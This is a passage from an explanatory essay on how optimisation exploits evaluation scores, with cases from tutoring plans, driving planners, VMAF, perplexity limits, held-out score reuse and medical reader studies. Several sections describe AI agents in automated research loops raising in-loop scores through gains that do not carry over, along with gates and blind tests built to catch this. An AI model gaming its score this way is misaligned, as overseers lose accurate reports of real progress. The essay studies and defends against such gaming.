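Many teachers would start with guidance and then withdraw some of it, so that the learner comes to rely on it less. That plan gets 0.6, while the plan that never reduces support gets 0.8. If f(a) is the value of option a, the score is

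S = ½ [ f(a₁) + f(a₂) ]

Each term depends on only one activity, and f is the same in both, so the total is highest when both activities use the highest-scoring option. Better values in the tables might change which option that is, but the highest-scoring plan would still repeat it. The index keeps f the same by applying the learner's starting conditions to all five activities. If f changed to reflect a more advanced learner by the second activity, a varied plan could score highest.

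### What happened when the index rose

The researchers first audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 cases. Its average index was +0.29, and 96% of its plans scored between 0 and +0.5. To correct the weakest kinds of plan, they needed a model whose weights they could change, so they trained Qwen3-32B on 589 cases. The target plan for each case used the highest-scoring option at every decision, so it made the same choices in all five activities. On 200 new cases, the trained model repeated itself in every plan, and its index averaged +0.42, compared with +0.30 for the untrained model.

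The experiment tests whether the highest-scoring plans are any good. It can't show how soon trial and error would have found the flaw, because the trained model's target plans already contained the repetition.

Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the plans from 1 to 5. In the first round, they saw Gemini's plans for the 30 cases with the lowest index and the eight cases with the highest. Several weeks later, they saw the trained model's plans for the same 30 cases and Gemini's original plans for the other eight, without knowing what had changed.

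| Cases | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The ratings of the unchanged plans make it unlikely that the educators had become stricter. The switch from Gemini to Qwen is another possible explanation, but for the same 30 cases, the untrained Qwen model had almost the same index as Gemini and repeated its choices about as often. No educator rated the untrained model's plans, which weakens this control.

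The corrected plans also had worse explanations. During training, the researchers had paired each choice with a stock phrase, and the model copied 748 of its 750 explanations word for word from these phrases. The explanations hardly mentioned the learner, which may account for part of the fall in ratings, and repetition probably accounts for part of it too. Of educators' comments on the weakest aspect of a corrected plan, 19% to 25% were about monotony, compared with at most 3% for the original plans. Corrected plans had an average rating of 2.2 when the rater complained of monotony and 3.2 when the rater didn't.

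The average adaptation index also rose despite a loss on one of the five decisions. The trained model gave all 200 new learners the same type of mental task, repeated practice, so it no longer adapted that decision to the learner, and the score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04. Gains on the other four decisions more than made up for the loss.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can be valid as a measure and still be unsafe to optimise. The algebra supports this, but their index isn't a clear example of a valid measure. Before the training, the educators' ratings showed no relationship to the index, and the lowest-scoring plans got about the same ratings as the highest-scoring ones. Since 90% of those ratings were 4 or 5, they may have varied too little to reveal a relationship.

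The researchers tried to repair the index by assuming that the learner advances during the plan. Repetition then scored highest in only 45 of 432 combinations of conditions, but the index still disagreed with the educators. The corrected plans scored 0.34 and the originals 0.27, and other assumptions about the learner's pace never significantly reversed that order.

They also trained models to correct one type of decision while keeping variety in the plan. The best of these reached an index of 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the fully corrected one. They infer that a high index is possible only with repetition. That may be too strong, because each of these models corrected only one of the five types of decision, and a varied plan that improved all five might score considerably higher.

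### Driving plans that the score cannot tell apart

In the tutoring study, the researchers built both the score and the training that exploited it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined driving software that other developers had already optimised for a public benchmark, NAVSIM. The software, called a planner, proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives the path, and the benchmark computes

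PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time gap to a collision and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, so a car that leaves the road scores 0 however much progress it makes.

Driving on the wrong side of the road has no direct effect on this score. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical in everything the formula measures, but one path in each pair ran against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score within each pair was about 0.00002.

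The formula scores comfort only as pass or fail, so a barely tolerable plan gets the same comfort score as a very smooth one. Only 0.14% of the plans failed.

The simulator removes further differences before scoring. A controller steers the simulated car along the requested path, and the benchmark scores the car's motion, not the path. Smoothing the paths of one planner, DiffusionDrive v2, removed more than 70% of the jitter in its heading but changed its average score by less than 0.01.

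Most of the planners first learned to imitate human drivers. ReCogDrive and NoRD then used reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward, while Qwen-Drive used similar reward terms and added one for staying close to the human driver's path. TOAD searches for a path with a high predicted PDMS without changing the planner's weights, and it penalises discomfort and departures from the original plan.

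| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive improved its score but got worse at things the score didn't measure, while NoRD improved at both. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which probably excludes the most jagged ones. All three planners optimised scores that are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but the effect on unscored behaviour also depended on the planner.

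### Retesting the optimised planners

Zhu and colleagues first rescored the same plans with EPDMS, a newer version of the score that includes driving direction and lane keeping. ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's gain from its first version to its second fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer benchmark's full test requires new plans in both original and synthetic scenes. On that test, the changes for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were also indistinguishable from zero, but NoRD improved from 0.178 to 0.257.

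The second retest let the planners react to the consequences of their own driving. In 288 difficult scenes, each planner drove for four seconds and replanned every half second from its new position. In one condition, a controller steered a simple model of a car along each plan, as in the original benchmark. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car at the exact positions in the plan.

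| Planner | Gain in PDMS with controller | Gain in PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 with playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller. Earlier playback runs suggest how this happened. In 83% of its plans, Qwen-Drive predicted that it would soon slow down, but half a second later it usually made a new plan with a higher speed. When the researchers made it keep its first plan throughout, switching between controller and playback changed its score by only 0.005, so the reversal seems to depend on replanning.

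These results show that some of the gains depend on a particular controller. A developer who retested only with that controller would have seen all five planners improve. The results don't prove that the optimised planners would be worse on the road, because neither condition used a real car and playback ignores a vehicle's physical limits.

### Netflix's repair of VMAF

Evaluators can sometimes change a score's formula so that a known trick no longer works. Netflix did this with VMAF, a score that predicts how good viewers will think a compressed video looks. VMAF combines several simpler measures in a way learned from viewers' ratings, and engineers use it to compare codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), Netflix's own account, explains why sharpening a video or increasing its contrast can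 raise the score, even when overdone.

One ingredient of VMAF, called VIF, estimates how much of the original picture's information reaches the viewer. It treats the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. Compression usually makes g less than 1. Raising the contrast by half makes g equal to 1.5 and adds no noise. For a patch of picture whose signal is A times as strong as the noise in the viewer's visual system, the measure then reduces to

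VIF = log(1 + g²A) / log(1 + A)

If A is 10, the score is 1.32. A perfect copy scores 1, so the altered picture gets a better score than the original would.

Netflix's variant, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), treats any g above 1 as exactly 1 and puts a similar limit on the ingredient that measures detail. Li compared the two scores on a single frame, without the usual cap of 100 on VMAF:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
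|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread out (histogram equalisation) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by an encoder tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The tuned encoder wins on VMAF but loses on VMAF NEG. This is partly because Netflix chose to make VMAF NEG measure compression without giving codecs credit for enhancing the picture, even though viewers like some enhancement.

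The limit stopped these simple tricks, but others still worked. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) searched automatically for settings that would raise each score. They raised VMAF by up to 218.8%. Combining a brightness-curve adjustment with sharpening raised VMAF NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. In a comparison by 114 viewers, most videos processed to raise ordinary VMAF looked no better than the originals, and that combination looked worst. However, viewers tended to like tone mapping, which compresses the range of brightness.

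Training a codec on VMAF NEG caused a much larger failure. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) retrained the decoders of three image codecs, leaving the compressed files unchanged. For one codec, VMAF NEG rose from 79.8 to 85.1 while PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 dB, which corresponds to roughly 60 times the squared error. Its decoder covered the picture with horizontal lines, and the other two added checkerboard patterns.

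Adding fidelity measures to the loss avoided this failure. When VMAF NEG made up 80% of the weight in the picture-quality part of the loss, and squared error and a multi-scale version of SSIM shared the rest, the first decoder reached a VMAF NEG of 81.8 with a PSNR of 31.1 dB. Because the loss now included squared error, PSNR was no longer an independent check. Fingscheidt and colleagues inspected sample images but ran no viewer study, so the evidence that the pure VMAF NEG loss fails is stronger than the evidence that the mixed loss improves what viewers see.

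The evidence is mixed on whether the repair made VMAF less accurate. Li found that VMAF NEG matched viewers' ratings as well as VMAF did on two collections of compressed videos. *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021) found that VMAF NEG correlated less well with viewers' judgements than VMAF did. Fingscheidt and colleagues chose to train on VMAF NEG because an earlier study of the JPEG AI codec had found that it correlated better with human perception than other metrics did.

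Netflix released a new version of VMAF in June 2026 with the limit on enhancement on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, *VMAF v1*. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the old detail measure penalised lost detail but was less sensitive to distracting additions such as blockiness, so they added a measure of such additions. The new measure might also penalise the lines and checkerboards, but testing this would require training a codec on the new version.

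### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that AI developers agree on capability limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by altering the training set-up or the test format, and a limit would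 push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would stop the less capable model first. A developer evading the limit would try to raise the measured perplexity without making the model less capable. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using it alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much a limit should depend on it.

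### Checking the best-scoring outputs

Before adopting a score, an evaluator should find the highest-scoring outputs and have people look at them. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend publishing the best-scoring answer for every benchmark. Finding that answer for their index requires no AI, because anyone can read the best option for each decision from the tables.

Other scores take more work to check. In 274 of 450 difficult driving scenes, several of DiffusionDrive v2's candidate paths tied for the highest score but differed in jitter. An evaluator who inspects only one of the tied paths may happen to pick a good one, so it is better to look for the worst. VMAF's highest-scoring output is hard to calculate, so the evaluator has to search for it, for example by training a codec on the score. If the search finds only good pictures, a longer search or a different codec might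 still find bad ones.

A score can still be useful even if its highest value goes to a poor answer. An evaluator can use it to compare systems that nobody has optimised for it, provided it matches human judgement on their outputs. It can also be part of a training loss if other terms rule out the bad answers, as the fidelity measures did for the image decoder.

After optimisation, the evaluator has to check the score against human judgement again, using the new outputs. The sample should include some poor outputs, because ratings that are all high can't show whether a score works. In the tutoring study, the educators' agreement with one another was close to zero when nearly all the plans got high ratings, and rose to 0.27 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) after the corrected plans made the ratings more varied. Reporting simple measurements outside the score also helps, such as how often a tutor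 repeats itself or how far a car travels against the traffic.

If the evaluator changes the formula because of these checks, someone also has to inspect the outputs that score best under the new formula.

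## Held-out scores and the feedback they give away

Developers often keep some test data out of development to guard against a misleading score. The score on these data, called a held-out score, is most trustworthy the first time they see it. If they change the system because of that score and test again on the same data, the data have already influenced the system, even if nobody on the team has seen a test item.

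### The best of a hundred equal systems

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a developer has 100 systems that each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of a system's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 is again about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the top system will appear to score about 54%. On new questions it would score 50%. The effect is smaller if the systems tend to get the same questions wrong, as systems from one team often do. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the false gain would be about 2 points.

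Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show how this looks like steady progress to a developer who makes one change at a time. Suppose the developer tries 99 changes that make no difference, and keeps a change whenever the score beats the best so far. On average, the developer will keep about four changes and finish with the same false gain of 4 points. With 1,000 useless changes, the developer will keep six or seven and gain about 5 points.

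### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer can gain much more by combining the feedback from many attempts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 questions, 100 random lists would give a combined score of about 57%, and 1,000 lists about 71%. The best single list would score only 54% or 55%. On any other questions, the combined list would still be right half the time.

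Developers can do something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.

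The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data. The analyst had used those data only to check individual attributes, but in doing so had selected attributes that happened to fit them. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have solved the problem if the analyst had chosen the attributes and tested the classifier on the same data.

### The reusable holdout

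Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out data. The developer can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through the program. A typical query asks what share of examples a classifier gets right. The program then follows these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
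2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a classifier scores 80% on the training data and 78% on the held-out data, the program returns 80%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 70% instead, the program might return 70.6% and reduce the budget by one. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer can't find the exact held-out score by testing many slightly different classifiers.

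Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen error of the true population value until overfitted queries have used up the budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, because most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out data. The proof assumes that these examples are independent random draws from the population of interest, that each query averages values between 0 and 1, and that the developer has no other access to the held-out data.

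In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, though its answers could be off by up to 4 points. But the formal guarantee requires about 55 million held-out examples for 100 queries, with an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their simulation used looser settings. A developer with a few thousand test items can therefore copy the design and expect it to help, but can't claim the guarantee.

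### The Ladder

A leaderboard has an easier job, because it only has to show the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it is a clear improvement:

1. It scores each submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old best again.

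If the step is 1 point and the published best is 54%, a submission that scores 54.6% leaves the published best unchanged, while one that scores 55.3% raises it to 55%. The published best can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, so participants learn from most replies only that their attempt was not clearly better.

For a suitable step, the Ladder's published best is, with high probability, within roughly

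(log(kn) / n)^⅓

of the true best after k submissions, where n is the number of hidden items. On a leaderboard that publishes every score precisely, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's proof again assumes that the items are independent random draws. It also covers only the best score, so a participant may never learn how good a particular failed attempt was.

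Blum and Hardt also designed a version that has no fixed step and instead requires an improvement larger than the statistical uncertainty in the difference between two submissions. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and it produced a ranking very close to Kaggle's.

Participants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the hidden data set is small.

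### When reuse has done little harm

These results describe what could happen in the worst case, and the history of some popular benchmarks is more reassuring. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

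If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the later gains should have shrunk on the new images. The paper instead attributes the lower accuracy to slightly harder images. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that research on Kaggle contests also found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. A researcher who uses the test only to see whether a new system is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. If they are right, reuse is riskier when developers pursue every small gain. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an example from a contest to detect the Higgs boson, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, which used other data.

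Kaggle commonly keeps a second, private test set for the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private scores as a more accurate measure of a model's abilities, because participants can overfit to the public ones. Private data can still leak through scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 systems each had a 50% success rate on 100 tasks and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 19 percentage points better than it was. Real entries share many errors, so the true effect was probably much smaller, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

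### When an AI system does the tuning

Automated research loops make heavy reuse of a held-out score easy. In such a loop, a language model proposes a change to a training program, runs the modified program, and keeps the change if the score improves. It can do this hundreds of times without a person deciding whether a small gain is worth pursuing.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model for a logic-puzzle contest. In each round, seven AI workers tried different changes, and an eighth ran the unchanged recipe to help measure how much scores varied by chance. The system compared an internal score with the contest's public leaderboard.

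| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the workers concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness. The internal score on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. Some candidates reached an overall internal score of 0.93 to 0.94, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then changed its search policy to accept a lower internal score if the leaderboard score improved.

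The final model scored 0.86, against the leader's 0.87, and came eighth of about 4,000 entries. Without an outside score, the system could not have detected that the third round's internal gains were mostly false. But it used the leaderboard as the deciding measure after every round, so the final 0.86 is also a score it was optimising. Four rounds probably didn't inflate that score much, but a test the system had never used would be better evidence.

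### In-loop, audit and blind scores

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, separate three scores that such a loop might otherwise mix up:

- The AI agent sees the in-loop score and tries to raise it.
- Only a separate program, the gate, reads the audit score. Every ten attempts, it compares the audit gain with the in-loop gain. If the in-loop gain is too far ahead, it restores an earlier version and tells the agent so without revealing any numbers.
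- The blind score plays no part in the loop, and the researchers calculate it once, after the run has ended.

They tested loops of 300 attempts on four tasks. In one task, the agent improved the training of a small model on school mathematics problems. The in-loop score was accuracy on development questions from the same collection. The audit used science questions and harder mathematics, and the blind test used another set of word problems. With no gate, in-loop accuracy rose by 11.7 points, but only 38% of that gain carried over to the audit.

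Averaged over all four tasks, the results were:

| Loop | Gain carried over to audit | Gain carried over to blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 41% |
| With gate | 67% | 62% |
| With more varied proposals | 71% | 67% |
| With both | 79% | 74% |

The plain loop kept making the same kinds of change. By the 200th attempt on one task, 74% of the changes it had accepted adjusted the optimiser or learning rate. Many of these improved the in-loop score but not the audit score. The "more varied proposals" condition favoured rarer kinds of change and rejected near-copies of recent ones. Combining it with the gate reduced the in-loop gain by only about 2%.

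A gate could give away information about the audit, since the agent learns when it has failed. It seems to have given away little, because the blind percentage was 3 to 5 points below the audit percentage in every loop, including those that never read the audit.

A gain might also fail to carry over because the tests measure different abilities. To check this, He and colleagues applied 12 changes that earlier work had shown to be useful, and on average 93% of their gain carried over to the audit. For eight changes designed to help only the in-loop score, 11% carried over. For a loop that drew its changes at random from a fixed list, 74% to 81% carried over, although its in-loop gains were only about half as large. The difference between the tests therefore explains only a small part of the plain loop's shortfall. On one task, an average of 46% of the plain loop's gain carried over after 300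 attempts, compared with 31% in a separate single run of 1,000 attempts.

### How often researchers keep a clean test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of AI systems that help to improve themselves or other systems, including 90 that call their work recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 54 reported a test on tasks that were not used to choose the system. Another 14 had also used their test tasks for selection, such as choosing the best version. Five used held-out tasks for only part of their main result, and eight didn't explain how they separated the test tasks from the development tasks. The remaining nine reported no test beyond the development tasks.

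The figure of 54, or 60%, is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and in a random sample that people checked, only 45% of such studies had a clean test.

In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. This is not a failure rate, because most studies didn't report both kinds of score in a way that would reveal a gap, and some of the gaps concerned a baseline or a rejected candidate. One coding agent improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to develop it, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. In another study, researchers retested 23 selected candidates and found that 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average later, as the example with 100 equal systems predicts.

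### Secret questions and an independent scoring rule

Keeping test items secret prevents a developer from fitting the system to them, but it doesn't correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing, such as a plate-reading program that accepts smudges as letters. Thresholdout and the Ladder have the same limitation, since both estimate a metric's value on new items.

Chen and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let b be the systematic error that the development judge makes in a system's favour, and let λ be the share of that error that the test judge also makes. If the rest of the test judge's error averages zero, then

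expected test gain − expected true gain = λ × (expected increase in b)

Suppose the development judge scores confident answers 5 points too high, and training makes every answer confident. If the same judge marks a secret test, λ is 1 and the result is 5 points too high. A judge with unrelated errors has a λ of 0 and adds nothing to the score on average. A judge from another company doesn't guarantee unrelated errors. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge raised its pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

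An independent rule doesn't make up for exposed items either. A program that compares answers with a correct key gives no extra marks for confident prose, but it will give full marks to a model that has memorised the key. Likewise, even with perfectly fair marking, the top scorer among the 100 equal systems in the first example would still have appeared 4 points better than it was.

### A workable order

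1. Write down the rule before development starts, or at least before anyone sees a test score. The plan should state the task, the scoring formula, the exact version of any judge, how the team will choose its final system and what gain would count as an improvement. It should also set the size of the test. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the difference between two systems near 50% has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a 2-point gain means little. With 10,000 questions, it is 0.7 points. Registering a dated copy of the plan lets other people check that the team followed it.

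2. Seal the data. Someone outside the development team should hold the items and answers, and should keep the audit set separate from the blind set. A set that decides when training stops also counts as used. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, for example, used 100 prompts with human-verified labels to decide when to stop training a judge, and tested the result on separate benchmarks.

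3. Limit and log the queries. A reply of "no clear improvement" gives away less than a score to three decimal places. The log should record each system submitted and the exact reply, and all of a team's accounts should share one limit. If a loop tries many candidates, the team can also run it with shuffled feedback to measure how large a gain selection produces by chance.

4. Evaluate once on the blind set, after choosing the final system. If the result is disappointing and the team carries on, that set becomes development data, and the next claim needs a new one. A claim that the training procedure works reliably also needs several complete runs, because one good system may have come from a lucky run.

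5. Publish all the attempts, including failed runs and versions tested privately. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions on a 1,000-question leaderboard and publishes only the best, it will appear up to about 2.4 points better than it is, and readers can't allow for this unless they know about the other nine.

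## Human readers as a separate check

Evaluators usually need human judgments to find out whether a scoring rule rewards the right thing, because sealing the test data doesn't show this. Medical imaging has well-developed methods for this called reader studies, in which several people judge the same images under controlled conditions. The result depends on the question they answer, since a radiologist may like the look of a scan and still miss the tumour in it. People can also stop being an independent check if developers train a system to win their approval.

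### Four kinds of reader study

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the reader sees one image with the signal and one without, and must pick the one with the signal. The proportion of correct choices estimates AUC directly, since AUC is the chance of getting such a pair right. The FDA team's readers took this kind of test when they picked the doublet in each pair of brain images.

Forced choice suits simulated images, which are cheap to make. Patients with a confirmed disease are scarcer, so clinical studies usually show one case at a time and ask how suspicious it looks. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain why such ratings measure the same thing. In their example, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems:

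| True status | Definitely normal | Probably normal | Questionable | Probably abnormal | Definitely abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (58) | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Abnormal (51) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

Pairing every normal scan with every abnormal one gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 of them and the same rating in 310. If each tie counts as half a correct choice,

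AUC = (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893

The reader never saw the scans in pairs, but the ratings show which scan in each pair the reader would have picked. The pairs overlap, so they provide much less information than 2,958 separate choices would. The standard error is 0.032.

A coarse rating scale produces many ties and can make the AUC too low. In a simulated example from *Reader Studies* (Gallas, 2006), five categories yield an AUC of 0.64 and a 100-point scale yields 0.77. Fitting a smooth curve to the five-category ratings raises their AUC to 0.77. Gallas also warns against pooling different readers' ratings into one curve, because one reader's 60 may be another's 80. Calculating an AUC for each reader and averaging the results is safer.

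The other two designs don't need a right answer. In a blind preference test, people choose the better of two versions without knowing where each came from, as in the listening test of speech models trained on PESQ. In a quality rating, people score each output on a scale, as the educators did with the tutoring plans. Both designs work in areas such as speech and teaching, where there may be no fact to check, but they can't show whether the people were right.

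Preference tests are good at revealing small differences. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), readers who saw compressed and uncompressed images side by side judged the uncompressed one better 66.8% of the time. A rating scale was significantly less sensitive to the difference. But a difference that people notice only when comparing images side by side may not matter in ordinary use.

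### Planning the comparison

A test that is too easy can't distinguish between two methods, so Gallas recommends a pilot study to set the difficulty. One way to do this is with a staircase, which makes the signal fainter after N correct answers in a row and stronger after each mistake. It settles at the level where the chance of N correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then pᴺ = 0.5, so a staircase with N = 2 settles at 71% correct and one with N = 4 at 84%.

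Readers need practice before the test, because otherwise they will improve during it and their results will favour whichever method comes later. Gallas's rule of thumb is a quarter as many training images as test images. Showing the test images in random order spreads any remaining improvement across the methods. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual arrangement in radiology, where the same radiologists read the same patients' images from both methods, often at least a month apart so that they don't remember the cases.

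The readers shouldn't know who has the disease or how common it is in the sample. Studies often include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them cancers. A radiologist who knew that proportion might have called more of the doubtful cases malignant.

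Someone also has to establish the right answers. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, studies commonly use independent experts who take no part in the readings. Biopsies and follow-up are stronger evidence where they are available. If the right answers come from one of the methods under comparison, the study will favour that method.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose the main outcome, called the endpoint, before seeing results. For a faster or cheaper method, the aim is often to show that it is not much worse than the old one. To show this, the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, and requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie below it. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a large loss. With a margin of 0.05 in AUC, an estimated loss of 0.01 passes if its interval runs from −0.02 to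 0.04 but fails if it runs from −0.06 to 0.08, although the loss isn't statistically significant in either case.

### Why more cases cannot replace more readers

Readers differ in how much they benefit from a new method. Suppose it raises AUC by 0.05 for the average radiologist, but the gain varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.06. Even with unlimited cases, which would measure each reader's gain exactly, the average gain of four readers would have a standard error of 0.06/√4 = 0.03. That average would typically have to exceed about 0.095, almost twice the true gain, to be significant in a standard test. With 16 readers, the standard error is 0.015 and a gain of about 0.032 is enough.

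Extra cases reduce only the uncertainty about which patients happened to be in the study. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate how the two numbers trade off in practice. They used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a similar study would need:

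| Readers | Cases |
|---|---|
| 8 | 134 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 3 | More than 2,000 |

The five-reader and eight-reader studies each require a little over 2,100 readings, counting both kinds of MRI. With three readers, even 12,000 readings would not be enough, partly because three people give only a rough idea of how much radiologists vary, so the test requires stronger evidence.

An evaluator can avoid this requirement by treating the readers as fixed, which means drawing conclusions only about the people who took part, not about other radiologists. A study with five readers then needs only 126 cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend this approach when a study has fewer than four readers, and they complain that researchers often don't state which population their conclusions cover.

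### Faster prostate scans

In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) collected both diagnoses and image ratings. They took scans from 120 patients and discarded part of the data to simulate scans three and six times as fast. A neural network trained on patients from another hospital then reconstructed the images. At six times the speed, the main anatomical scan (T2-weighted) would take 33 to 87 seconds instead of three to nine minutes.

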